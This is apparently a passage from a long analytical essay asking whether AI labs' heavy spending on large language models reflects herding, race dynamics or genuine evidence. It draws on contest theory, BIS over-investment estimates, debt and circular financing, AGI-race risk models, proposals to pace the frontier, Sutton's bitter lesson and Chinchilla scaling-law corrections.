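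That was not necessarily herding. Google had been cautious partly because it guessed that users would not accept a chatbot that was often wrong. ChatGPT's popularity showed that people wanted one anyway, which Google could not have learned from internal tests. Fear of losing its search business presumably mattered too. But demand for a chatbot had little bearing on whether language models lead to AGI.

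Google also changed its priorities. In April 2023 it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and the combined organisation put much of its effort into Gemini. But Alphabet's capital spending barely changed in 2023 and rose sharply only in 2024. The delay suggests that Google waited for further evidence rather than copying blindly, although data centres also take time to plan and build.

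Elad Gil, Collison's co-host, told Pichai that researchers at other labs consider Google less convinced about AGI than they are. Pichai pointed to the increase in Google's capital spending, from $30 billion to about $180 billion a year, and argued that a company would not spend that much unless it took the rate of progress seriously. Spending can evidently serve as proof of commitment, as DiMaggio and Powell would expect, even if that is not its main purpose.

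### What happened at Meta

Meta looks more like a case of herding, because its own chief AI scientist, LeCun, thought the industry was on the wrong route. He had founded Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, and spent his last years there on systems that predict the results of their actions. By his account in French Tech Journal, Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, supported this work.

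In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, its latest language model. Outside researchers criticised it and accused Meta of misrepresenting how good it was. Zuckerberg then spent billions of dollars on a new laboratory to pursue superintelligence, much of it on recruiting people from rivals. French Tech Journal reports that one part of the laboratory, called TBD Lab, was meant to connect FAIR with the Llama group, and that FAIR got drawn into TBD Lab's short-term goals. There was also talk of restricting what researchers could publish. LeCun left in November to found AMI Labs. He says he remains on good terms with Zuckerberg and Bosworth.

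Meta has explained the changes differently. In a public letter in July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the company had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, that the improvement was slow but undeniable, and that superintelligence was now in sight. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR but none at TBD Lab. Alexandr Wang, whom Zuckerberg had hired to run the division, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Neither man mentioned following competitors, but a company would be unlikely to give that reason publicly.

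In the terms of the cascade model, LeCun's opinion was private information that pointed away from LLMs, and Meta overrode it. But Meta also knew a good deal about LLMs at first hand. It had published a language model as large as GPT-3 in May 2022, before ChatGPT, and had developed several generations of Llama since. The failure of Llama 4 might have counted against the whole approach if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not been getting much better results from similar methods. Their results suggested that Meta had carried out the work badly, so hiring the people who had done it well was a reasonable response.

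In 2025 Meta copied its rivals' methods and hired their staff, but it had made language models a priority long before. The change that year was that it left less room for other approaches. LeCun's complaint is strongest on this point, because Llama 4's failure did not show that world models deserved less attention.

### How to tell learning from herding

Firms also converge when a method visibly works. Few people would now describe the switch to neural networks after AlexNet as herding. Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI measures AI models' performance, replies to LeCun in the DT Next article that progress is not slowing and that language models keep taking on new tasks.

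Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, agrees with LeCun that current technology does not lead to true intelligence. But he points out that it is increasingly useful in lucrative work such as programming, and that LeCun's newer methods are unproven. A company whose directors all shared Kambhampati's view would still build LLMs, even without a rival to copy. The number of companies building LLMs is therefore weak evidence of how many of them believe LLMs will lead to AGI, or why they believe it.

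Learning and herding can both lead laboratories to make identical choices, so the choices alone cannot show which occurred. Researchers who study cascades experimentally face the same difficulty. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Kariv, 2004) addressed it by having participants reveal their beliefs as well as their choices. For AI companies, the equivalent would be internal forecasts and board papers. The charge of herding would fail if these showed that a company's own experiments had persuaded it to build LLMs, but it would have strong support if they showed that directors had overruled researchers who rated another route higher, merely because competitors were building LLMs.

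Outsiders can look for herding in what a company copies. DeepSeek published R1 after OpenAI had reported large gains from o1, so it was following a result. A company would look more like part of a herd if it adopted a rival's plan before there were any results, or repeated an experiment after it had failed elsewhere. The labs shifted effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning at about the same time, as a herd would, but they were moving towards the method that was producing better scores.

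A serious failure would be more revealing. If labs build LLMs because of what they have inferred from one another's choices, one or two credible public findings in favour of another route should lead some of them to switch. Executives protecting their reputations might stay with LLMs despite the same findings and switch only when a prominent competitor did, since they would no longer be alone.

If concern for reputation keeps people working on the same approach, those with secure reputations should find it easiest to leave. LeCun, Sutskever and David Silver fit this prediction, since all three left large AI organisations to start companies that would try something different. Their departures also support LeCun's claim that it is hard to deviate inside such an organisation. Zuckerberg is a counterexample, because he is freer than almost any other executive to ignore what other laboratories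 are doing, yet he moved Meta closer to their approach.

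## Competitive pressure and the economics of a race

In a podcast interview in September 2025, Zuckerberg said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he thought spending too little on AI was the greater risk. If Meta planned for superintelligence in five years and it became possible in three, he argued, the company would be poorly positioned for what he expects to be the most important technology in history. Pichai had made a similar argument to Alphabet's investors in July 2024, saying that the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater" than the risk of over-investing, partly because Alphabet could find other uses for surplus data centres.

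Both men compared future losses and did not mention money already spent. Someone with serious doubts about AI could make the same comparison and still spend heavily. Suppose that building quickly wastes $200 billion if superintelligence comes late, while building slowly costs the company $1,000 billion if superintelligence comes early. Building quickly is then the better bet if the chance of an early arrival is above one in six. An outsider who sees the company build quickly therefore learns little about whether its managers think success is likely.

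By February 2026 Pichai had a further reason to invest, as he told analysts that Alphabet was short of computing capacity even as it expanded. This suggests that customers were waiting for the new data centres. Some of those customers, including Anthropic, are AI labs competing with one another, so it is hard to separate ordinary demand from demand created by rivalry.

### A contest for one prize

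A firm can spend more than it would like without making a mistake. Economists show this with a model called a contest, in which every entrant pays its costs but only one or a few win the prize. In the standard version, which Gordon Tullock described in 1980, n identical firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

If a firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, its expected profit from competing for a prize worth V is V·x/(x + Y) − x. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by one dollar, which happens when V·Y/(x + Y)² = 1. Since the n firms are identical, Y equals (n − 1)x, so x = (n − 1)V/n². With five firms and a prize of $1,000 billion, each firm spends $160 billion and together they spend $800 billion. Each firm's one-in-five chance of winning is worth $200 billion, so its expected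 profit is $40 billion.

All five firms would do better if each halved its spending to $80 billion. Each would still have a one-in-five chance, and its expected profit would triple to $120 billion. But if one firm then went back to $160 billion, its chance would rise to one in three and its expected profit to $173 billion, while the expected profit of each of the others would drop to $87 billion. A firm that alone cut its spending to $80 billion while its rivals stayed at $160 billion would expect to make $31 billion instead of $40 billion.

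| Number of firms | Each spends, $ billion | Together they spend | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 5 | 160 | 800 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 10 |

This supports the critics' view that rivalry can push companies into spending they would all prefer to avoid. But firms in a contest still respond to evidence. If the five firms learn there is only an even chance that anyone can win the prize, its expected value falls to $500 billion and each firm cuts its spending to $80 billion. Since they would spend a little even on a long shot, the fact that they continue is weak evidence that the route is sound, and the amount they spend is better evidence of what they expect.

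The model also casts doubt on whether rivalry fully explains the boom's growth. A firm with no rivals would need to spend almost nothing, so the start of serious competition after ChatGPT could have set off a surge. But going from two firms to ten raises total spending only from $500 billion to $900 billion. The five largest spenders more than tripled their capital expenditure between 2024 and 2026, with much the same competitors throughout. The simplest explanation within the model is that they came to expect a larger prize. They may have been wrong, and the prize may be sales of computing power instead of AGI.

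Tullock's contest assumes a prize of fixed size, so nearly all the spending in it is waste, but real data centres serve customers, and building more of them might bring AGI sooner. Losers in the model keep nothing, whereas a company that came second to AGI would still own its data centres, which makes a large investment less risky. The result also depends on how strongly spending affects the odds. If doubling its budget multiplied a firm's odds against each rival by 2.4 instead of 2, each of the five firms would spend $200 billion, and their combined spending would equal the whole prize.

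The firms also choose their budgets once, all at the same time, whereas AI companies watch one another and revise their plans every quarter. The economist Martin Shubik showed in 1971 how this can go wrong, using an auction for a dollar in which the runner-up must also pay their bid. If one person has bid 95 cents and another has bid a dollar, the first loses 95 cents by stopping. If they bid $1.05 and the other gives up, they lose only 5 cents, so raising the bid is worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that the other will stop. When both reason this way, they can end up paying several dollars between them. Each bid made sense given what the bidder expected from the other, though an onlooker might accuse them both of the sunk-cost fallacy.

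### Estimates of over-investment

*The AI investment race* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, applies contest theory to AI. In it, the economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul models firms that compete for a few dominant positions. Firms spend somewhat less when a contest has several winners. In a 1996 model by Derek Clark and Christian Riis, which the paper cites, splitting the $1,000 billion into two prizes of $500 billion would reduce each firm's spending from $160 billion to $135 billion.

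Investment in Rungcharoenkitkul's model also produces something useful, so the best amount for society is well above zero. Firms exceed it because each counts the revenue it takes from rivals as a gain, although society gains nothing when a customer moves from one company to another. Rungcharoenkitkul sets the model's numbers using company accounts and disclosed deals, and cautiously estimates that firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. The estimate rises to about three times if demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall. Extra computing power then mostly pushes prices down, and a company can grow only at its rivals' expense.

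The five largest spenders will invest roughly $785 billion in 2026, although not all of that is for AI. If this total were 1.5 times the efficient level, about $260 billion would be excess. If it were three times the efficient level, about $520 billion would be excess, and the efficient amount would be about $260 billion, which is still more than the companies spent in 2024. So even the harsher estimate leaves room for a very large build-out. But the efficient amount depends on how productive AI turns out to be, and the model doesn't address whether language models can become AGI.

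The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the same model to estimate what the AI industry as a whole would have left after paying for its investment and debts. It compares a scenario in which AI delivers the expected revenue with one in which AI is half as productive as companies expected and lenders withdraw some of their money. The surplus shrinks as total commitments for 2025 to 2030 rise from $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion, and it could become negative in the second scenario. On present plans, the five companies' capital spending since the start of 2025 will pass $2 trillion during 2027.

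The report compares AI with the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s, the late 1920s and the dotcom years. Each began with a real breakthrough, attracted more money than it could repay and ended in a recession. These cases give some support to the critics' financial argument, but the railways worked, so the comparison doesn't support their technical argument.

All these estimates assume that AI companies are in a contest. The BIS says only that a belief that there will eventually be few winners "may" partly drive the investment. Its model can be used to estimate how much a race would distort spending, but not how much racing drives the companies' decisions.

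### Inferring expectations from budgets

The calculation of a 2.7-fold rise in AI productivity rests on a different assumption, that companies invest to maximise their value. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a company keeps adding AI capital until the last dollar invested earns just enough to cover the return investors require and the equipment's loss of value. The stock of chips and data centres a company wants therefore rises in proportion to AI's productivity. Wachter and Wachter reach the figure of 2.7 by working backwards from the investment planned through 2027.

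They then allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance in each of two years. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative economic growth by 2030. By contrast, Daron Acemoglu started from the tasks AI can perform and estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. If Acemoglu is roughly right, the companies are making an enormous mistake.

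There is a reasonable case for trusting the companies' judgement. As Wachter and Wachter point out, the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their spending, so their managers have good reason to be careful. But the investor Gavin Baker said in 2024 that Google's co-founder Larry Page had often told colleagues he would rather go bankrupt than lose the AI race. Someone who meant that literally would not be maximising the company's value. The remark is second-hand and Page no longer runs Google, though he and Sergey Brin still control most of Alphabet's votes.

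The calculation assumes that the companies are rational, so it cannot test the critics' charge. If the companies had planned to spend twice as much only because they feared one another, Wachter and Wachter's method would have produced a higher estimate of AI's productivity. A real test would measure that productivity without using the companies' budgets, and then compare it with those budgets.

In a race, companies' spending can overstate what the technology can produce, even if every company is rational. In the five-firm contest, the last $1 billion a firm spends raises its expected winnings by about $1 billion, so the investment looks worthwhile to the firm. But all of that gain comes out of its rivals' expected winnings, because the extra spending doesn't make the prize larger.

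Nobody designed the two models to fit together, so this calculation of rivalry's possible effect is rough. If rivalry had led companies to want 1.5 times as much AI capital as its productivity justified, the inferred rise in productivity would be 1.8-fold instead of 2.7-fold. If rivalry had led them to want three times as much, the rise would disappear.

### Racing towards a possible catastrophe

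Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a race to build AGI, which could ruin everyone, including the winner. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the risk rises. Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value.

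A simplified example with a fixed level of risk shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $2,000 billion, whichever firm builds it. If there is no catastrophe, the first firm to build AGI gains $1,000 billion. A firm with no rivals would expect to gain $800 billion and lose $400 billion, so it would go ahead. With five firms equally likely to win, each expects to gain $160 billion but still lose $400 billion, so all five would prefer that nobody built AGI. Yet a firm that drops out while the others continue still faces the $400 billion expected loss and gives up its chance at the gain, so it stays in.

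Dziuda described the firms' reasoning in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public-policy school where two of the three authors work. Since a catastrophe would affect the firms anyway, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to develop it. It also suggests that their calls for regulation may be sincere, because common rules would reduce the pressure on each firm to neglect safety.

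In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more money always speeds up the race but doesn't always make it more dangerous. When there are few competitors, extra resources can lead them to spend more on safety too. The researchers therefore find that limiting access to computing power could backfire in some markets, while mergers could reduce the risk.

The paper gives less support to critics of language models than it might appear to. The firms in its model race because they think AGI is within reach. If they thought language models were a dead end, they would see little prospect of winning a prize or of being harmed by a catastrophe caused by a rival's language model. The paper's model can therefore explain why companies continue despite danger, but not why they would continue on a route they expected to fail.

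### Debt and circular deals

In a standard contest, the value of the prize limits what sensible firms will spend. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (Kuhle, 2026) describes a case in which this limit doesn't hold. The paper is mainly about people who compete for high-paying jobs by getting more education, but it also applies the argument to AI. If each improvement in a model is worth more than the last, a company may never reach the point where further spending stops being worthwhile, and would then invest as much as it can borrow. Kuhle's example is Google, which had a cash flow of $165 billion in 2025 and planned to invest $185 billion in AI in 2026.

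Whether this applies to AI depends on how quickly progress becomes more expensive. Suppose every doubling of a company's spending improves its model by the same amount. Spending grows without limit only if each improvement at least doubles revenue. If each improvement raises revenue by 50%, the company should eventually stop increasing its spending, however fierce the competition. Kuhle assumes the general shape of this relationship and does not measure it for AI.

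The companies have begun to borrow more. In January 2026 Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) predicted in *Financing the AI boom* that AI firms would have to turn from their own cash to debt, and judged the risks to financial stability moderate. By October Eren (2026) wrote in *Building AI on credit* that a rising share of the spending was financed by long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* that AI accounts for nearly half of new investment-grade bonds (the safer kind of corporate debt) and 87% of venture capital.

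In a typical off-balance-sheet arrangement, a separate company borrows the money, builds a data centre and leases it to a technology company. The debt therefore does not appear among the technology company's borrowings. The BIS notes that many of these long leases include exit clauses. This matters to the argument about persistence because a tenant that can leave is less committed than the length of its lease suggests. If it left, lenders and builders would bear much of the loss.

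Some of the remaining money circulates within the industry. In circular financing, a company invests in a customer or supplier, so the two firms are linked by both shares and sales. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, which uses the money to buy chips that cost $3 billion to make. Overall, the chip maker has paid out $3 billion and received shares it values at $10 billion. The lab has obtained its chips without needing an outside investor. If the lab fails, the chip maker loses both the value of its shares and a customer.

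Such links are common. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 1,246 AI firms, 55.2% of the money invested between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. Of the money in deals between AI firms, 46.4% went into deals where an investor and the recipient also did business with each other. This second figure is on the high side because it counts an entire funding round even if only one investor did business with the recipient.

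These deals can have sensible motives, because a supplier knows how fast a customer's use of its products is growing, which an outside lender may not, and a lab may need to secure scarce chips. But observers can mistake the investments for independent evidence of confidence in the lab, when they come from companies that profit from its purchases. An investor who counted Nvidia's stake in OpenAI and Nvidia's sales to OpenAI as separate signs of demand would count some of the same money twice.

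In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, debt and circular deals let firms commit early in the hope of a head start, which makes a crash both more likely and more severe. Part of the reason is that AI hardware is specialised. If one company failed by itself, its rivals could buy its chips, but if AI revenue disappointed across the industry, the likely buyers would also be short of cash and the chips would sell for very little. A single firm's failure could also spread to the companies that own its shares or depend on its orders.

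In her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* to the US Senate's banking committee in June 2026, Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, called the turn to debt a strategic choice shaped by a concentrated market and "a perceived race" to build AGI. She said that OpenAI had agreed to deals worth over a trillion dollars, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, and that its suppliers would suffer if its revenue fell short.

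Myers West documents the deals in detail but cites no evidence for the motive. Companies would also borrow if they expected good returns and had run out of cash. She also warns that the market is placing "a singular bet on AI", at the expense of manufacturing and other industries. She is objecting to AI's share of investment, and her objection would apply equally if the companies were building something other than language models.

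Debt lets companies spend more on the race than their own earnings would allow, but it also gives lenders the power to end it. TechNode Global reports that Chia Der Jiun, the head of Singapore's central bank, told an investment conference that the race might slow if somebody won it, or if investors lost faith and charged more for financing. Lenders have no scientific reputation to defend, so they are less likely than a lab's founder to excuse several bad models in a row. A loss of confidence among lenders would mainly affect OpenAI, Oracle and the specialist firms, because Microsoft and Alphabet have older businesses that would survive a failure in AI and that they can borrow against.

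### Proposals to slow down together

If rivalry forces labs to go faster than they want, they should welcome limits that apply to all of them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon voiced support.

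On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal. They wanted labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

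Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. This training can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

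These proposals fit the view that rivalry constrains the labs, since the restrictions would also apply to competitors. They also fit the possibility that the labs want to raise their profits. In the five-firm contest, a joint cut in spending triples each firm's profit, even though the contest involves no danger. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. An agreement among the leading labs could also protect those labs by making it harder for new firms to catch up.

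Whether labs would keep such an agreement depends partly on how dangerous they think racing is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop AI while safety research advances at a slower, fixed rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Suppose each firm's profits grow by 4% a year if both race, and by 2% if both go at half speed to stay level with safety research. Both firms would gain from slowing down only if the danger from racing were equivalent to at least a 2% yearly risk of disaster.

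Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race if the danger is low enough. If it is high enough, racing no longer makes sense, and firms can slow down without a government forcing them to. In between, either outcome is possible, because each firm does what it expects the other to do. Slowing down is harder when firms can hide their progress, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. AI labs keep models in-house before release, so a workable agreement would probably need a way to inspect them.

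The labs have some freedom to act without an agreement, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Cutting investment would be a more serious test of that freedom, and by early December no leading company had offered to do so.

The proposals also fit poorly with the idea that the labs know language models are failing. A company with no prospect of superhuman AI would have little reason to limit it, except perhaps to make its product sound impressive. A limit based on text prediction would make sense only if labs expected to keep building language models, because a system that learned from video or from playing games would have no meaningful score at predicting text.

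### Why the race is over language models

Rivalry can explain how much companies spend without explaining what they spend it on. The large technology companies were competing in AI well before they settled on LLMs, and with quite different technology. In January 2016, Facebook and Google DeepMind were both working on programs to play the board game Go at a professional level. DeepMind succeeded first, by combining neural networks with reinforcement learning and a search through possible moves.

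A race rewards a company for finding a better route. Suppose one of the five firms in the earlier contest discovered a method that gave it twice as much progress per dollar. If each firm still spent $160 billion, that firm's chance of winning would rise from 20% to 33%, and its expected profit from $40 billion to $173 billion. A company that believed language models were a dead end, and that it had a better method, would have a strong competitive reason to switch.

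Time pressure could still distort the choice. Suppose language models offer a 50% chance of AGI in five years and another route offers a 70% chance in ten. A company with no rivals might prefer to wait for the better odds. But suppose a competitor is already building language models, and only the first company to reach AGI gains anything. If the two companies' chances of success with language models are independent, choosing language models too gives the company a 37.5% chance of winning, counting ties as half a win. The slower route gives it only 35%, because the competitor may finish first, so competition favors the route less likely to produce AGI.

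But the critics say that language models have flaws that no company can fix by scaling. In that case, the models will work for every company or for none. Joining one competitor then gives only a 25% chance of winning, because the two companies succeed together and split the prize. Joining four competitors would give a 10% chance, while the slower route gives 35% in both cases. So the more the companies' success depends on the same technical question, the more a race for AGI should encourage some of them to try something else.

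Competition for today's customers favors language models because they bring in money at every stage of their development, while a company on another route might have nothing to sell for years. Microsoft, for example, could not easily tell the businesses that use its software to wait for a better kind of AI while Google sold them a working assistant. But this pressure doesn't oblige companies to put their long-term research into the same technology, and a company as rich as Alphabet or Microsoft can afford to sell one kind of AI while it looks for another.

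## The case that labs are following the evidence

A company with no past investment and no rivals might still have built ever larger language models, because each increase in scale had so far produced a better one. Advocates of scaling say the labs persist because of these improvements. Their case depends on what executives knew when they committed the money, so results in 2026, good or bad, don't determine whether a decision made in 2020 was reasonable.

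### The bitter lesson

Advocates often begin with *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. Sutton finds a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes theirs.

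The computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching through huge numbers of moves. This dismayed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of chess. The same happened 20 years later in Go, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that this happens because researchers plan as if computing power were fixed, when it keeps getting cheaper. He thinks search and learning can make use of any amount of it.

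Sutton also mentions something like sunk cost, researchers' "psychological commitments to investment in one approach or the other", but in his examples the people who resisted change were the ones building in human knowledge, as Marcus still recommends.

Sutton's essay appeared a year before GPT-3 and doesn't mention language models. It gave executives a reason to prefer general methods, but not language models in particular. It also assumes that computation will get cheaper, whereas by Genewein and colleagues' figures the labs have obtained most of their extra computation by spending more. Sutton's history is therefore little help in judging whether a method deserves a budget that grows 2.5-fold a year.

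Sutton doesn't think that LLMs follow the lesson either. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Patel from September 2025, he agreed that they use massive computation, but called them "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" because they learn from what people have written. He expected them to run out of such text and lose to systems that learn from experience, by acting and seeing what happens. He argued that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say but not what will happen in the world, and that in ordinary use it gets no feedback on whether it was right.

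Patel asked why a lab couldn't start with an LLM and then train it on experience, as labs already do in mathematics. Sutton replied that starting with human knowledge had always been possible but had always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that people get psychologically locked into that approach. The history of Go partly supports him. DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But the program that started from human games was the first to beat a champion, so a lab in a hurry could reasonably start from human data too.

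In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". He wants to build an agent that keeps learning on about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. He doesn't dismiss LLMs entirely. On Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimated that they amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, though that seems hard to measure.

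The same week, according to 金's report *强化学习之父* (2026), Sutton told the World AI Conference that AI had become very useful and created real economic value, but that training on fixed data had reached its ceiling. He gave AlphaGo and AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for olympiad mathematics, as proof that learning from experience works. AlphaProof is an awkward example for him because DeepMind built it by combining a pretrained language model with reinforcement learning, the combination Patel had suggested.

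### A formula for a model's error

Sutton's lesson was a generalisation from history, but scaling laws gave the labs quantitative evidence. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls along a power law as its size, data or computation grows. In a power law, every tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same proportion. Some of the trends held over more than seven tenfold increases. Kaplan and Dario Amodei, a co-author, helped found Anthropic the following year.

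Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

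The table applies the formula to Chinchilla, to a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data, and to Gopher, DeepMind's earlier and larger model.

| Model | Ideal loss | Added by limited size | Added by limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 1.690 | 0.084 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Ten times both | 1.690 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
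| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 0.3 trillion tokens) | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |

Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times the computation. This halves the reducible error, the part of the loss that scaling can remove, from 0.247 to 0.124, but lowers the total loss by only 6%. Halving the reducible error again would take another hundredfold increase. The computation used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate each halving takes a little over three years.

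In Gopher's row, the formula shows that the model gained little from its size and lost a lot from having too little training text. Hoffmann and colleagues used this to predict that a smaller model trained on more text would beat it on the same computing budget, and Chinchilla did.

For a tenfold increase in computation, Kaplan's team had recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much data, whereas Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Kaplan's use of a single training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Between the two papers, several labs followed the best evidence available, which was wrong about how to divide computation between model size and data, and trained very large models on only about 300 billion tokens each.

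The newer formula needed correcting too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colours and positions of dots in a chart, and found that the published constants fitted them badly. This was because DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early and the constants had been rounded. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 overstates the error from limited data by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The published formula implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale needed about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected formula gives about 20, in line with DeepMind's two other methods.

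With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's reducible error is 0.157, and ten times the parameters and data cut it to 0.069. This is a larger proportional drop than DeepMind's original constants gave, but from a lower starting point. The corrected formula puts the ideal loss at 1.82 instead of 1.69, so even unlimited scaling could lower Chinchilla's loss by only about two thirds as much as the original constants suggested.

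DeepMind had also claimed far too much precision in its estimate of how fast model size should grow with computation. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow margin of error would have required about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered data from another of DeepMind's charts and found a margin more than forty times as wide as the published one. The main finding, that model size and data should grow together, still held.

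An executive planning a larger model needs a formula that stays accurate beyond the data it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the losses of larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in computation between the smaller and larger runs widened. Scaling laws were therefore a good reason to fund the next model, but a weaker one to fund models several generations ahead.

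The supply of text is another limit. Ten times Chinchilla's training text is 14 trillion tokens, which labs have already reached. A second tenfold increase would take 140 trillion tokens, and a third would take 1,400 trillion. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated the world's usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion. Sutton's point about the limits of the internet therefore also applies to the formula, which assumes that more text of the same kind will always be available.

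### Why lower error doesn't guarantee useful ability

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them have little to do with the abilities people care about. The same improvement in loss can also have very different effects on different tasks. An agent that must get 50 steps right in a row will finish about 0.5% of its jobs if it gets each step right 90% of the time, and about 60% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. Raising per-step accuracy from 50% to 60% would make no visible difference, because the agent would still almost never finish.

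This makes results from large training runs easy to misread. With DeepMind's constants, a tenfold increase in computation, split equally between model size and data, cuts the reducible error by only about 29%. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after a much larger pretraining run, many users thought it only modestly better than its predecessor. Critics took this as a sign that scaling had failed, yet the loss could have fallen exactly as the formula predicts. The scaling laws included diminishing returns from the start, but they don't show whether another 29% reduction is worth ten times the money.

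Genewein and colleagues, who work at one of the companies that rely on scaling, say the question of how computation turns into ability is "hard to answer". They find scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but cite cases where simple scaling laws fail. The Chinchilla formula also does not cover reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

### Forecasts made in advance

OpenAI made an unusually strict test of its own method with GPT-4. Its March 2023 technical report says that, shortly after training began, the company used only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation to predict GPT-4's final loss on code excluded from its training data. The prediction was very accurate.

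OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, using models with up to a thousandth of its computation. Those forecasts were mostly accurate too, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest. The report also describes a test of whether models can judge if a past bet was wise without being swayed by its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI published all these predictions after it knew the results, so readers have to trust that it left out no failures.

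Scaling also surprised people who had no stake in it. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked competitive forecasters to predict the best score an AI model would get on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. On average they expected 57% by June 2022 and 63% by June 2023. The language model Chinchilla scored 67.5% in March 2022.

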